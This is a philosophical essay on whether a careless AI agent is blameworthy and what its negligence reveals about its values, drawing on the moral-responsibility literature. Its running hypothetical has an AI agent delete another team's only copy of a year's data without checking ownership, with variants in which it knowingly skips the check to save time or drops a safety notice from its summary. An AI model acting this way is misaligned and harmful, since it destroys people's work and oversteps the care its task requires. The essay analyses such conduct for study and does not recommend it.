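# Blame and value diagnosis in judging AI negligence

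## Two questions about a careless AI system

When an AI system causes harm through carelessness, whoever judges the case has to ask whether the system is to blame and whether its carelessness is evidence of what it values, meaning what it gives weight to when it acts. Philosophers have long argued about both questions as they apply to people, mostly under the heading of moral responsibility. Their arguments are now relevant to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out tasks on a computer with little step-by-step supervision.

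In an invented example, a researcher tells an AI agent to free disk space on a server that several teams share. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one that nobody has opened for four months, and deletes it without checking who owns it. A single command, which the agent had permission to run, would have shown the owner. The folder belonged to another team, which kept the only copy of a year's measurements there.

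The agent clearly caused the loss, but causing a loss does not by itself make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates this with a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. It therefore remains open whether the agent is to blame for the deletion and whether the deletion shows that it gives too little weight to other people's data.

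The answers serve different people. The team that lost its measurements may want to know whether anger at the agent is justified. The researcher has to decide whether to let the same agent work on the backup server tomorrow, for which the agent's values matter more than its guilt. Value diagnosis here means inferring what a system values from its conduct, in order to predict or correct its behavior rather than to blame it.

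### Accident, negligence and recklessness

Both verdicts depend heavily on what the agent knew. If it did run the command, but the record named the researcher's own team because an administrator had mislabelled the folder months before, then the agent took the care that the situation called for, and the loss was an accident. *Recklessness and Responsibility* (Albuquerque, 2024), a doctoral thesis on what people must be aware of to be responsible, starts from a similar human case. A pharmacist fills a prescription from a container that holds the wrong medicine, and the customer has a minor seizure. Nobody forced the pharmacist to do this, so only his ignorance could excuse him, and we would want to know how he came to be ignorant.

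In the original version, the agent never checked, and the possibility of another owner played no part in its processing. This is negligence, which means failing to take the care a situation calls for while unaware of the risk. If the agent had instead written in its working notes that the folder might belong to another team, and deleted it anyway because that was the quickest way to finish, this would be recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

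Similar terms appear in the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes on which Albuquerque draws. The Code lists four culpable states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. An agent that had read the other team's name on the folder and deleted it anyway would have acted with knowledge, and one that deleted it to hurt that team would have acted with purpose. Recklessness in the Code requires a risk that is both known and unjustifiable. If the full disk had been about to bring down the whole server, deleting a doubtful folder might have been justified. Albuquerque adds that what counts as a risk depends on how a reasonable person with the same evidence would see it, not on the agent's own opinion. An agent can therefore be blameworthy for taking an unjustified risk even if it did not believe the risk was unjustified.

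Real logs will probably contain fewer clear cases than this. An agent might recognise that deleting things on a shared server is dangerous in general without recognising that this particular folder could be someone else's. Albuquerque would count that as enough awareness for blame, provided the agent was also disposed to form the more specific belief. Or the agent might know that it is skipping the ownership check and will therefore stay ignorant of something, but nothing in its processing connects that ignorance with harm to anyone. Albuquerque calls this pure epistemic recklessness and argues that we may criticise such an agent's habits of inquiry but should not blame it for the harm.

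It also matters what the agent was aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a case in which John presses a wall button, a treadmill starts under Mary, and Mary falls and breaks an arm. John might have been unaware of what he was doing, of its moral significance, of its consequences, or of the alternatives open to him. The agent in the example was aware that it was deleting a folder, but not that the folder was another team's only copy of something. The answer to "Did it know what it was doing?" therefore depends on how the action is described.

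This kind of ignorance is ignorance of fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* contrasts it with moral ignorance, using the example of a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that a safety lock is still engaged. The pilot is missing a fact about the aircraft, whereas a morally ignorant agent has the facts but does not see that they make the act wrong. An agent that knew whose measurements it was deleting, and saw no reason in that to hold back, would be morally ignorant. In that case, the value question is fairly easy to answer. A purely factual lapse is harder to diagnose, because a missing fact can have many causes, and only some of them involve what the agent cares about.

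### What blame responds to

To be blameworthy is to deserve resentment, indignation or a similar response for what one did. Causing harm and having a fault are not enough to make something blameworthy. A worn-out disk has a fault and can destroy a year's measurements, but it doesn't deserve resentment.

The modern discussion of these responses goes back to *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson's (1962) lecture at the British Academy. Strawson asked his audience to imagine someone treading on his hand. The pain may be equally sharp whether the person slipped while trying to help or acted in contempt, but normally only the contempt would cause strong resentment. Strawson concluded that resentment is a reaction to the quality of other people's wills, meaning how much regard for others their conduct shows. He included indifference and lack of concern alongside ill will, which is why negligence can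 be a candidate for blame. The careless agent bore the other team no malice, so if its conduct showed anything bad, it was too little concern for the team.

Strawson describes two kinds of plea that can soften resentment. Philosophers now call them excuses and exemptions, terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Gary Watson. An excuse, such as "he hadn't realized" or "he didn't mean to", presents this one injury as consistent with proper regard, but leaves the person open to resentment in general. An exemption, such as "he's only a child", presents the person as someone we don't, at least for now, hold to the ordinary demand for regard. We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone exempt, and see a being to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Developers already treat AI systems largely this way, and they literally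 train them. That doesn't settle whether every AI system is exempt from blame, but value diagnosis can go ahead without an answer, because one can ask what a system gives weight to while taking a wholly objective attitude towards it.

Someone can also deserve blame even when others ought not to blame them. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that blaming a blameworthy person may do more harm than good, or may be hypocritical if the critic is guilty of the same thing. Practical measures are a separate matter. Hieronymi (2019) distinguishes sanctions, which a person or institution creates and attaches to violations, from consequences that merely follow, such as a hangover after drinking or a dirty kitchen after a party. Sanctions raise questions of fairness that such consequences do not. If the company takes away the agent's permission to delete files as a penalty for breaking a rule, it imposes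 something like a sanction. If it does so because it expects more deletions, it is taking a precaution and need not first decide what the agent deserves.

### Two senses of responsibility

In a 1996 paper, Watson argued that "responsible" has two senses, a distinction that comes closest to the two questions about the agent. An act is attributable to an agent when it comes from the agent's own values and so shows where the agent stands. An agent is accountable for an act when others may fairly hold the agent to a demand and respond adversely if the agent fails to meet it. Accountability raises questions of fairness because it involves what other people may do, not just the agent's relation to its own conduct. For instance, Watson thought we might be more lenient in holding a man to account if squalid early circumstances had made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for the standards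 in question, even if his acts expressed exactly what he was like.

*The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (Levy, 2005) summarises Watson as holding that accountability requires a reasonable opportunity to avoid breaking the standard. This opportunity can be indirect. A doctor who lacks the skill to treat patients safely is still accountable for harming them if she could have declined the post. Attributability requires much less control. An act can express my attitudes even if I never had a say in acquiring them, as long as it comes from those attitudes and not from hypnosis or someone's interference with my brain.

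In the case of the deleted folder, attributability depends on where the deletion came from. The deletion expresses something about the agent if the agent chose the folder by size and age alone, but not if a bug in the file tool passed the wrong path to the delete command. Accountability depends on whether the agent had a fair chance to avoid the loss. It had a command for checking ownership, and perhaps it could have handed the job back. But the command is of little use to an agent that never considers ownership, and theories of negligence disagree about whether such an agent still had a fair chance.

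Value diagnosis is close to attributability but involves less. Watson held that calling conduct shoddy is already, in one sense, blaming the agent for it, whereas the researcher who wonders about the backup server wants only to predict the system's behavior and perhaps correct it. Whether anyone can find bad values in an agent without blaming it is disputed.

Watson's distinction shows that ignorance might excuse for either of two reasons. In Strawson's lecture, "he hadn't realized" excuses because it suggests that the person's regard for others was in order. If the agent is excused on that ground, the same finding clears its values, so the verdicts on blame and on values cannot differ. Ignorance might instead excuse because an agent that does not know of a danger has no fair chance to avoid it, which leaves open how much the agent cared. Strawson himself did not rest responsibility on quality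 of will alone. De Mesel reports in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* that Strawson later listed knowledge and the ability to do otherwise among the conditions of responsibility. Anyone who wants to excuse the agent and still worry about its values needs the excuse based on a fair chance.

### Why the value question matters for AI

When judging people's carelessness, we usually focus on blame. With AI systems, there is a practical reason to give the question of values at least as much attention, which an early definition of alignment illustrates. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he used the narrower label "intent alignment" for the same property.

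The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Christiano's example is an assistant that believes the operator likes apples and goes out to buy some, when the operator in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. In the same way, an aligned system may misunderstand an instruction, make an honest mistake about a folder, or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

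A careless mistake may be compatible with alignment. Christiano expected an aligned system to decide whether to ask a question by weighing how important the decision is to the operator, how confident the system is in its own guess, and how annoying the question would be. He allowed for mistakes about when to ask, so an agent that skipped the ownership check because, say, it overrated the nuisance of an interruption would still be aligned on his account. An agent that skipped the check because it gave little weight to others' losses is a different case, although the log of commands might look exactly the same. Teaching the ownership command may be enough to fix the first agent, but the second would have little reason to use it, and may well go wrong in the next task where somebody else's interests are at stake and no instruction mentions them.

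This definition does not perfectly fit the case of the deleted folder. Christiano's definition relates a system to its operator, but the measurements belonged to other people. Their interests count under the definition only because the researcher presumably does not want colleagues' work destroyed. If the researcher did not care, an agent could be aligned in Christiano's sense and still give too little weight to other people's data. In that respect, the question about the agent's values covers more than Christiano's definition does.

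Christiano also conceded that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He warned against equating a system's incentives with the objective its developers optimised it for. Humans are optimised for reproductive fitness, he argued, but it would be wrong to say that they are motivated to maximise it. The researcher therefore cannot infer the agent's values from its training objective, and conduct such as the deletion is important evidence of them. When applied to an AI system, "values", "concern" and "awareness" refer to functional states that shape its behaviour, such as how much weight ownership carries in a choice, or whether a risk figures in the processing that leads to an act. This usage doesn't assume anything about whether the system is conscious.

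The two questions about the agent have opposite answers on one family of views. Its defenders, often called volitionists, hold that nobody is to blame for a lapse they were unaware of, unless it results from an earlier wrong they committed knowingly. Levy, a volitionist, accepts that we may still judge the agent's attitudes to be bad. On this view, if the agent never registered that the folder might be someone else's, and no earlier knowing wrong explains why, it is not to blame for the lost measurements. The deletion may still be evidence that it gives too little weight to other people's data. The general claim to test is that unawareness removes blame but does not undermine the inference about values.

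## Whether an unaware system can be blamed

The volitionist excuse for the agent that deleted the measurements matters only if the agent can deserve blame for something, and we don't yet know whether any AI system can. Suppose the agent would deserve blame if it had deleted the folder knowing what it was doing. We can then ask whether its ignorance excuses it. Most philosophers who have discussed the volitionist argument think it excuses far too many people. They disagree about where it goes wrong, and whether the agent is to blame depends on who is right.

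### What the agent would have to be aware of

An agent might be unaware of its act, the act's moral significance, its consequences or the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records disputes about the last three. Some philosophers think an agent is to blame for a consequence only if it foresaw exactly the kind of harm that occurred, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed. An agent that expected a colleague to spend an hour restoring a backup would pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. Levy adds that agents are to blame only if they believed they had an alternative, such as leaving the folder alone. Carolina Sartorio disagrees and holds that someone who believes they have no alternative can still be to blame, as long as that belief plays no part in their decision.

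Moral significance is the most contested of the four. The agent may have to believe that the deletion is wrong, or it may only need to be aware of a feature that makes it wrong, such as the destruction of a colleague's only copy. An agent could easily mention the lost copy in its working notes without using the word "wrong". Volitionists require the belief that the act is wrong, but they don't require that the belief amount to knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar in its place. The man correctly believes that he has arsenic, but he doesn't know it, because he has no good reason to trust the chemist. He is as much to blame as if he had known.

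Philosophers also disagree about whether a stored belief counts as awareness. An occurrent belief is one that a person is consciously thinking at the time, whereas a dispositional belief is one they hold without having it in mind, as a driver believes all day that red means stop. Leaving consciousness aside, the closest equivalent to an occurrent belief in an AI agent is information used in the processing that leads to the act. The agent's stored beliefs would include what it learned in training, for instance that shared servers usually hold several people's files. They might also include text that it read earlier in the job and could still use, but that plays no part in its choice. Volitionists generally require occurrent belief for awareness, so they would consider the agent ignorant even if it had stored every relevant fact.

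### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman first published the argument in 1997, and Rosen gave a well-known version of it in 2004. It depends on the idea of a benighting act, which is the philosopher Holly Smith's name for an earlier act or omission that leaves an agent ignorant of something it later needs to know. A pilot who skips a safety briefing performs a benighting act if the briefing would have told her about a fault. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

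1. An agent that does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if it is to blame for the ignorance.
2. An agent is to blame for its ignorance only if the ignorance results from a benighting act for which the agent is to blame.
3. Blame for a benighting act requires the same as blame for any other act, so the agent must either have known that the benighting act was wrong or be to blame for not knowing.
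4. Therefore, blame for an ignorant wrong must always go back to a wrong that the agent committed knowingly.

The most intuitive part of the argument is that blame for a wrong done in ignorance depends on blame for the ignorance. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a walker named Ed who strays onto private land. If Ed carelessly missed clear signs, he is to blame for not knowing where he was, and so for trespassing. If he watched for signs and still missed them, he has an excuse. Rosen insists that the issue is whether Ed was at fault for not knowing, not whether he could have known. Suppose someone had slipped a map of the property lines into Ed's backpack without telling him. He could have learned the truth by opening the bag, but he had no reason to look there, so he isn't to blame.

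The argument goes back to earlier acts because we have no direct control over our beliefs. Ed cannot decide to believe that the land is private. He can only do things that tend to produce true beliefs, such as looking for signs or asking a farmer. So if he is to blame for his ignorance, it must be because of something he did or failed to do earlier. But Ed might not have realised that he ought to look for signs. Then we have to ask whether he was to blame for not realising that, and so on. Rosen concluded that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", meaning an act that goes against the agent's own judgement about what it should do.

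This condition is hard to meet. In Rosen's version, an agent who knows that an act is morally wrong still counts as ignorant if it doesn't believe that it should, all things considered, refrain. In his 1999 notes, Rosen gives the example of Bonnie, who takes a taxi that had stopped for a stranger in the rain with two children. She knows that she has no right to the taxi and doesn't care. Rosen treats her indifference as a kind of ignorance, because she fails to see how much other people's claims matter. He then adds that a rare virus had recently rewired her brain and turned her from a decent person into a selfish one. Since she did nothing wrong to cause this ignorance, he concludes that she is not to blame for taking the taxi.

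Bonnie is like an AI agent whose training left it giving little weight to other people's data. If Rosen is right about her, the agent would have an excuse even if it had known whose measurements it was deleting, and its bad values would be part of that excuse. Rosen called this extension of the argument "highly tendentious", and many people will feel that Bonnie's indifference is exactly what makes resentment appropriate. Philosophers who tie blame to quality of will base their reply on that reaction. We don't need to settle Bonnie's case to judge the agent in the original example, because that agent was unaware of a plain fact about who owned a folder.

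Volitionists accept that their argument overturns much of our ordinary blaming. Zimmerman and Levy think that people rarely do something knowing that it wrongly keeps them ignorant, so most blame for ignorant wrongs is mistaken. Rosen argued instead, in 2004, that even if knowing wrongs are common, we can hardly ever tell that one has occurred. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his main reason, which is that akrasia looks just like ordinary weakness of will. The akratic person still believes the act is wrong while doing it, whereas the weak-willed person talks himself out of that belief at the last moment and so acts in temporary ignorance. Other people see the same behavior in both cases, and even the person concerned may not know which it was.

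Rosen's doubt about evidence is the easiest part of his argument to resist. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, points out that people often feel guilty while doing something, try to hide it, or later admit that they knew better. He allows that each sign can mislead, since someone might hide an act they believe is justified only because other people would object. But we can have good evidence that someone knowingly did wrong without being certain of it.

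Evidence of what an AI agent was aware of is better in some ways than evidence about a person, and worse in others. A log may preserve every command and working note, while nobody has such a record of a doctor's morning. An agent that wrote "I should ask the owner first, but this is faster" has left clearer evidence of what it knew than most people ever do. But an agent's working notes may omit things that influenced its choice, and an apology written afterwards may be only a plausible reconstruction. Finding out what a model was aware of is a practical problem, and Rosen's general pessimism about human minds doesn't settle it.

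### Tracing the deleted folder

To apply the argument to the agent, suppose it had been working for several hours. Near the start, it read a request posted on the server for everyone to contact a folder's owner before deleting anything. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of the job grew too long, the agent wrote a summary that left out the request, and continued from that summary.

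On the volitionist view, the agent is not directly to blame for deleting the folder, because it had no thought of another owner at the time. It was ignorant because it had skipped the ownership check. But if ownership never came up in its processing, it didn't realise that it was skipping anything important, and we have to look further back for a knowing wrong. Suppose instead that the agent had judged that it ought to run the check, since somebody might otherwise lose data, and had skipped it to save time. Skipping the check would then be a knowing wrong, and the agent would be to blame for the loss even if the danger no longer figured in its processing when it deleted the folder.

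The next act the agent might be blamed for is writing the summary. The agent left out the notice, which caused its later ignorance, and a careful agent would presumably have kept a warning about other people's files. Writing the summary was therefore a benighting act, but such acts can be innocent. If the notice disappeared along with hundreds of other lines and nothing in the agent's processing marked it as important, the volitionist finds no blame here either. If the agent recognised that it was discarding a safeguard it ought to keep, it may be to blame for the summary and, through it, for the deletion. If a separate program had produced the summary, leaving out the notice would not have been the agent's act.

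Even if the agent knew its summary was bad, there is still the question of how much it had to foresee to be blamed for the result. Miller, in *The Epistemic Condition*, discusses Manuel Vargas's example of "Jeff the Jerk", who as a teenager deliberately makes himself insensitive in order to be popular. Years later, Jeff is rude to someone without noticing. He seems to be to blame, though as a teenager he could not have foreseen that particular insult. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini answer that Jeff only had to be able to foresee that he would behave insensitively on some occasion. By that standard, it is enough that the agent, when it wrote its summary, could have foreseen that dropping the notice might lead it to destroy someone's files, even if it could not have foreseen the loss of these measurements. Miller thinks this standard may still require too little. A person can blamelessly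 fail to foresee what was foreseeable, so he argues that an agent must actually have foreseen the danger. On his view, the agent is to blame only if the risk to others' files occurred to it while it was writing the summary.

The only relevant thing that happened before the job was the training that made the agent likely to drop such notices. The agent did not carry out that training. In his 1999 notes, Rosen describes Gus, who hits an old lady while under the influence of a drug that destroys his self-control. If Gus took the drug deliberately to see what it was like, he is responsible for the assault. If somebody drugged him against his will, he may well have an excuse. An agent that training made careless is more like Gus in the second case. A model's own outputs feed into some kinds of training, so it contributes in a small way to what it becomes. For a volitionist, though, this would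 matter only if the model knew that it was making itself careless and judged that it should not. If the developers knew that they were rewarding speed over checking and released the agent anyway, they may be to blame for the loss, but that wouldn't make the agent guilty.

Blame could therefore attach to the agent at the deletion, the skipped check or the summary, but only if the agent acted knowingly at one of these points. People usually have many more such points in their past. FitzPatrick mentions drivers who know they should have their brakes checked but keep putting it off, and a forgetful doctor who knows she needs a colleague to double-check her orders but is too embarrassed to arrange it. The agent's relevant history may be only a few hours long, especially if it keeps no memory between jobs. The volitionist excuse will therefore often be easier to establish for an AI agent than for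 a person.

### Knowledge that the agent had but did not use

Many critics accept that blame requires awareness but deny that a person must be thinking at the time that the act is wrong. Otherwise, people could avoid blame by not thinking about whether their actions are right. An AI agent trained never to mention harm in its reasoning would avoid blame in the same way.

Zimmerman argues that culpability requires an occurrent belief about wrongdoing. Such a belief makes someone culpable, he thinks, only if it plays a role in their reasons for acting, and it can't play one if they don't have it in mind, because then they can't intend either to follow it or to ignore it. Rik Peels (2011) replied that beliefs influence our decisions all the time without coming to mind. Levy, who once required occurrent beliefs, also accepted stored ones by 2014. *Negligence is not ignorance* (Trofimov 2022) gives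 the example of an employer who thinks that women are unreliable and rejects the best candidate because she is a woman. His belief need not cross his mind, yet it helps to explain his decision, since he would probably have hired her without it.

Trofimov doubts that this helps with negligence. She discusses Rosen's example of a surgeon who gives a patient the wrong type of blood because it doesn't occur to her to check the records. The surgeon believes she ought to check, and this belief explains why she checks on other days, but not why she failed to this time. Trofimov therefore drops the requirement that the belief play a role in the agent's reasons. She argues that it is fair to blame the surgeon because the surgeon had "reasonable internal access" to the relevant fact, meaning she could have brought it to mind without undue difficulty. The surgeon had probably remembered to check for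 other patients that day. If a colleague had asked whether she should check the blood type first, she would have immediately answered "yes, of course".

If stored knowledge is enough, the agent is open to blame. It knew in general that shared servers hold other people's files and that deleting them can do harm. It would very probably have said yes if asked whether it should find out who owned the folder. But the stored-knowledge requirement then looks too easy to satisfy, because a large language model has absorbed advice about the proper way to do almost everything. Nearly every lapse would count as a failure to use something the model already knew.

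Someone can also know the relevant general facts without drawing the right conclusion from them. In *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, Clarke imagines a father, Bob, who parks outside his daughter's school in a space that the buses need from three o'clock. An argument with an administrator keeps him inside until after three. Bob believes that his car is there and that a car left there past three will block the buses, but he never concludes that his own car will block them. The agent may likewise have known that people keep data on shared servers without ever believing that this folder was someone's data. Trofimov's imagined colleague can't help us find out whether it had that belief, because the question supplies the missing thought. A model that readily agrees with users might also say "yes, of course" to a check that served no purpose.

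Someone might still resist by appealing to Levy's earlier position, from 2009, that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could arrive at by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason explicitly from a fact they don't have in mind. Trofimov's notion of access is meant to answer this kind of worry, since a fact that someone could easily call up is available for reasoning. Whether that makes blame fair depends on what "could" means, and the same question is the main difficulty for the view that the agent should have noticed.

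### Carelessness as a vice

FitzPatrick thinks blame can begin with an unwitting failure if the failure comes from a vice. His example is Mr. Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who believes that his treatment of poor families is just tough business. Potter has lived for years among people who see things differently, and he has dismissed them without serious thought. He never refused to listen while judging that he ought to. The regress argument therefore implies that he is not to blame, which FitzPatrick finds incredible.

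FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is culpable if the agent could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, given its abilities and opportunities, but failed to, either by going against its own judgement or by culpably giving in to a vice such as laziness, arrogance or incuriosity. Potter didn't know that he was being irresponsible about his moral views, but he knew in general why people should examine their beliefs. He would never have relied on a single adviser with a stake in the matter when analysing the stock market. FitzPatrick thinks this general knowledge makes it reasonable to expect more of him.

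Levy argued in 2009 that it isn't reasonable to expect Potter to reconsider. A person can rationally do only what they see some reason to do, and Potter sees no reason to reconsider. If he reconsidered anyway, it would be by accident or through a failure of rationality. Levy grants that Potter has vices, but Potter doesn't see them as vices, so he has no reason of his own to correct them.

Another difficulty Miller mentions is that if Potter can be directly to blame for unwittingly failing to listen, it's unclear why he can't be directly to blame for his unwitting ruthlessness. If he can, we don't need to trace the blame back to anything earlier. FitzPatrick answers that the ruthlessness is culpable only because Potter could have learned better earlier. We can judge those earlier failures without going back further.

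Suppose the agent in the folder case had a double standard like Potter's, and carefully verified file paths when a mistake would make its own task fail but hardly ever verified anything when only other people would suffer. It would then have known how to check and why checking matters, and FitzPatrick's account would give us some grounds for calling its ignorance culpable. If the agent was equally careless about everything, we might call that laziness or simply poor workmanship.

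Even the first pattern might not be enough for blame. FitzPatrick requires that the wrongdoer be to blame for giving in to the vice. He can say this of Potter because healthy adults in an open society keep reshaping their characters through their choices. An AI agent that starts each job with the same fixed dispositions has little or no chance to do that. It could still have acted better on this occasion, and FitzPatrick might think that sufficient. But his case for blaming Potter draws on years of missed chances to improve his character, which the AI agent did not have.

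### Whether the agent should have noticed

Capacitarians depart furthest from the regress argument, holding that an unaware agent can be directly to blame if it should and could have been aware. The standard illustration is George Sher's Hot Dog case (2009), quoted in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alessandra drives to school on a hot day to collect her children and leaves the family dog, Sheba, in the van. The pick-up has never taken long, but this time she spends hours sorting out a dispute about misbehavior and a badly handled punishment. She forgets about Sheba, and when she returns, the dog is unconscious from the heat.

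Most people think Alessandra is to blame, but neither of the usual explanations seems to fit. She is fond of the dog, so she didn't forget out of indifference. She also didn't knowingly take a risk earlier, since she had every reason to expect a short stop. Sher blames her because she could and should have remembered, and because her failure came from her own psychology, including traits that he thinks don't have to be faults, such as her concern for her children and her anxiety about conflict. Levy and Angela Smith both object that a lapse isn't blameworthy just because its causes are in the person's mind. For an AI agent, this part of Sher's account would exclude very little, because almost everything a model overlooks has its causes in the model.

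Clarke offers a more demanding test. In one of his examples, he promises his wife to buy milk on the way home, starts thinking about his work, and drives past the shop. He rarely forgets such things, so setting an alarm would have been excessive, and his lapse can't be traced to an earlier fault. He thinks he is still to blame, though not for much. On his account, an agent with the capacities of a morally responsible agent is to blame for an unwitting omission if it was free to do what it omitted and its unawareness fell below a standard that applied to it. The standard depends on the agent's abilities and situation. Clarke could easily have remembered the milk, because he nearly always remembers such things and nothing extraordinary distracted him.

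Clarke's account suits the agent well, because he applies it to a case that involves no forgetting. A workman throws slates from a roof into a busy street, and it never occurs to him to look whether anyone is below. Looking is an action, unlike realising that someone is there, and the workman could have looked. Likewise, the agent could have run the ownership command. It was also in a better position than Ed, because it knew that the command existed and what it was for, whereas Ed had no reason to suspect that there was a map in his bag. If the agent usually checks before deleting things, and nothing unusual interfered, Clarke's test suggests that it is to blame, provided that it is a morally responsible agent.

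Fernando Rudy-Hiller would go slightly further and blame the agent directly for its ignorance. Clarke thinks ignorance can be substandard without being blameworthy, and he compares it to other faults that people aren't to blame for having. On either view, the agent could still be to blame for deleting the folder.

One objection is that nobody notices things at will. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan challenge readers to "try thinking of what you are not thinking of, but should be". If the agent could not choose to notice the danger, they would say, it had no control over that danger. Clarke answers that you can ask yourself whether you are overlooking anything. But you must first think of asking, and the agent did not.

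Greenberg (2024), in *Could've known better*, shows that the objection partly depends on an ambiguity. Nobody can guard against a risk while remaining unaware of it, but an unaware person may still be able to guard against it, because they may be able to become aware of it. Greenberg points out that nobody can take a precaution while deliberately not taking it either, and we don't conclude from this that deliberate wrongdoers are unable to take precautions. He grants that we don't notice things at will but denies that this matters, since a person can catch a ball deliberately without having deliberate control over every small movement involved. In the same way, the agent may have been able to protect the folder deliberately even if it couldn't notice the danger at will.

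Greenberg's point refutes the claim that an unaware agent can never take care. We still have to say when an agent that failed to notice something could have noticed it, and our reactions to cases like Alessandra's may not be a reliable guide. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that bad outcomes lead us to read indifference into innocent lapses. Samuel Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that when people assign responsibility for forgetting, they mainly consider whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember.

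### When a model notices on some runs and not on others

Capacitarians usually have to guess what a person could have noticed. Sher asks whether the person would have noticed in a suitable range of similar situations, and Clarke looks at how the person has done in the past. Levy objects that Alessandra might rarely remember the dog in situations like hers, and that one imagined success would not be enough to show that she had the ability. Past success can also mislead, because people can lose abilities.

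We can often repeat the situation an AI agent faced. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same model can behave differently from the same starting point. Suppose engineers run the agent a hundred times on the disk-space task, and it checks who owns the folder in seventy runs but not in the other thirty, one of which produced the deletion.

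Greenberg distinguishes general ability from specific ability. A tennis player away from the court can play tennis in general, but can't play there and then. Blame plausibly requires the specific ability. The seventy careful runs are unusually good evidence of it, since the agent succeeded in exactly the same circumstances, with no external obstacle. In this sense the agent clearly could have known.

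Yet the repeated runs also strengthen Levy's worry about chance. He argues that we can't reasonably expect someone to do what they would do only by chance. Greenberg replies that what strikes us as important depends largely on our abilities and intellectual character, which are not a matter of luck. Both seem partly right about the agent. The seventy per cent rate is a fact about the model, but a careful run may differ from a careless one only by a random draw. It's hard to see why the agent in the careless run deserves resentment when the agent in the careful run does not, although we can reasonably criticise the model for failing so often.

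If we turned off the randomness and the agent overlooked the owner every time, we still couldn't conclude that it lacked the ability to notice. Rosen remarks that a sugar cube in an airtight jar is soluble, even though it cannot dissolve there. To test for that ability, we would have to vary the task slightly, perhaps by renaming the folder, and see how often the agent noticed. The result would depend on which variations we counted as similar enough to the original task.

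It would also depend on where each run began. The agent might notice in seventy runs out of a hundred if they began at the start of the job, in twenty if they began just after the summary that left out the notice, and in only two if they began just before the deletion. Greenberg warns against judging an agent's abilities only at the last moment. A friend who chose not to leave in time for a concert can't excuse himself by saying that he is now too far away. By the same reasoning, we should count the agent's earlier chances to notice, but not its training, over which it had no say.

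There is no particular rate of noticing above which a model "could have known". Clarke's standard depends on the agent's own abilities, so a lapse is clearly substandard for a model that notices ninety-nine times in a hundred but may not be for one that almost never notices. Oddly, this would make the more careful model more blameworthy for the same lapse, though the researcher would rightly prefer it for the backup server. Miller gives a reason to be lenient towards the careful model, since even conscientious people occasionally slip without any underlying fault.

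A low rate doesn't necessarily excuse the agent either. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless point out that someone with a good memory may often forget things because they don't much care about them. A model that notices other people's ownership in two runs out of a hundred might be unable to do better, or it might be able to notice but give ownership little weight. A capacitarian would excuse it only if it was unable. On this view, we may have to learn something about what the agent values before we can decide whether it is to blame.

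## What a careless act can show about what a system values

What people care about affects what they notice, check and remember, so a failure to notice something can be a sign of how much they care about it, even though nobody decides what to overlook. The agent that deleted the measurements likewise never weighed the other team's data against its own task. Whether an AI agent's failure to notice something is also a sign of what it values, and how strong a sign, depends on what else could explain the failure.

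### From caring to noticing

In a 2005 paper, the philosopher Angela Smith described how she forgot an old friend's birthday. She hadn't decided to forget it, yet both she and her friend felt that she owed an apology. Smith holds in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2008) that what we notice, what we neglect and what occurs to us reflect our judgments about what is important. That would explain why the friend might be hurt. Bernecker observes in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018) that we expect the people who matter to us to remember us, and that when they forget our birthday, we treat it as evidence that we aren't important enough to them.

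Levy points out that people who apologise for forgetting usually mention how busy, anxious or ill they have been. He thinks they say this to show that the circumstances were unusual and that the lapse therefore doesn't reflect how much they care. If Smith was under enough pressure that week, forgetting the birthday may show nothing about what she thought of her friend.

*Moral Worth* (Arpaly 2002) describes the connection between caring and noticing more fully. Arpaly understands concern as a kind of desire, and moral concern as an intrinsic desire for people to do what is in fact right. She names three "modestly reliable" signs of how deep a concern goes. People who care about something tend to have feelings about it, such as guilt at the thought of neglecting it. They are harder to deter from acting for its sake. They also notice things that other people miss, as a bird lover notices a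 bird on the roof. Whether or not AI systems have feelings, the other two signs have counterparts in an agent's log, which may show what the agent looked up and how easily it gave up a precaution that slowed it down.

Arpaly also distinguishes failing to see something from seeing it and not caring. One man doesn't notice that his clothes clash, while another notices but doesn't care enough to change. She admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Many people have wondered whether their spouse doesn't see the dust on the floor or doesn't mind it, and often the answer is a bit of both. Someone who cares little about other people's feelings gives them less thought and may become worse at perceiving them. Similarly, if nothing in an AI agent's training depended on who owned a file, the agent might never learn to recognise the signs that a file belongs to somebody else.

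Caring and noticing may not be as closely connected in AI systems as they are in people. Arpaly calls it "a feature of the human mind" that we learn more about what concerns us. We have some reason to expect a similar tendency in a trained model, because training strengthens the habits that help the model earn reward. But a model might reliably protect other people's files whenever someone mentions them and still hardly ever think of them unprompted. A reminder would be enough to make that model safe on the backup server, but would do little for a model that gave other people's files no weight even when it was aware of them.

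### Expression and evidence

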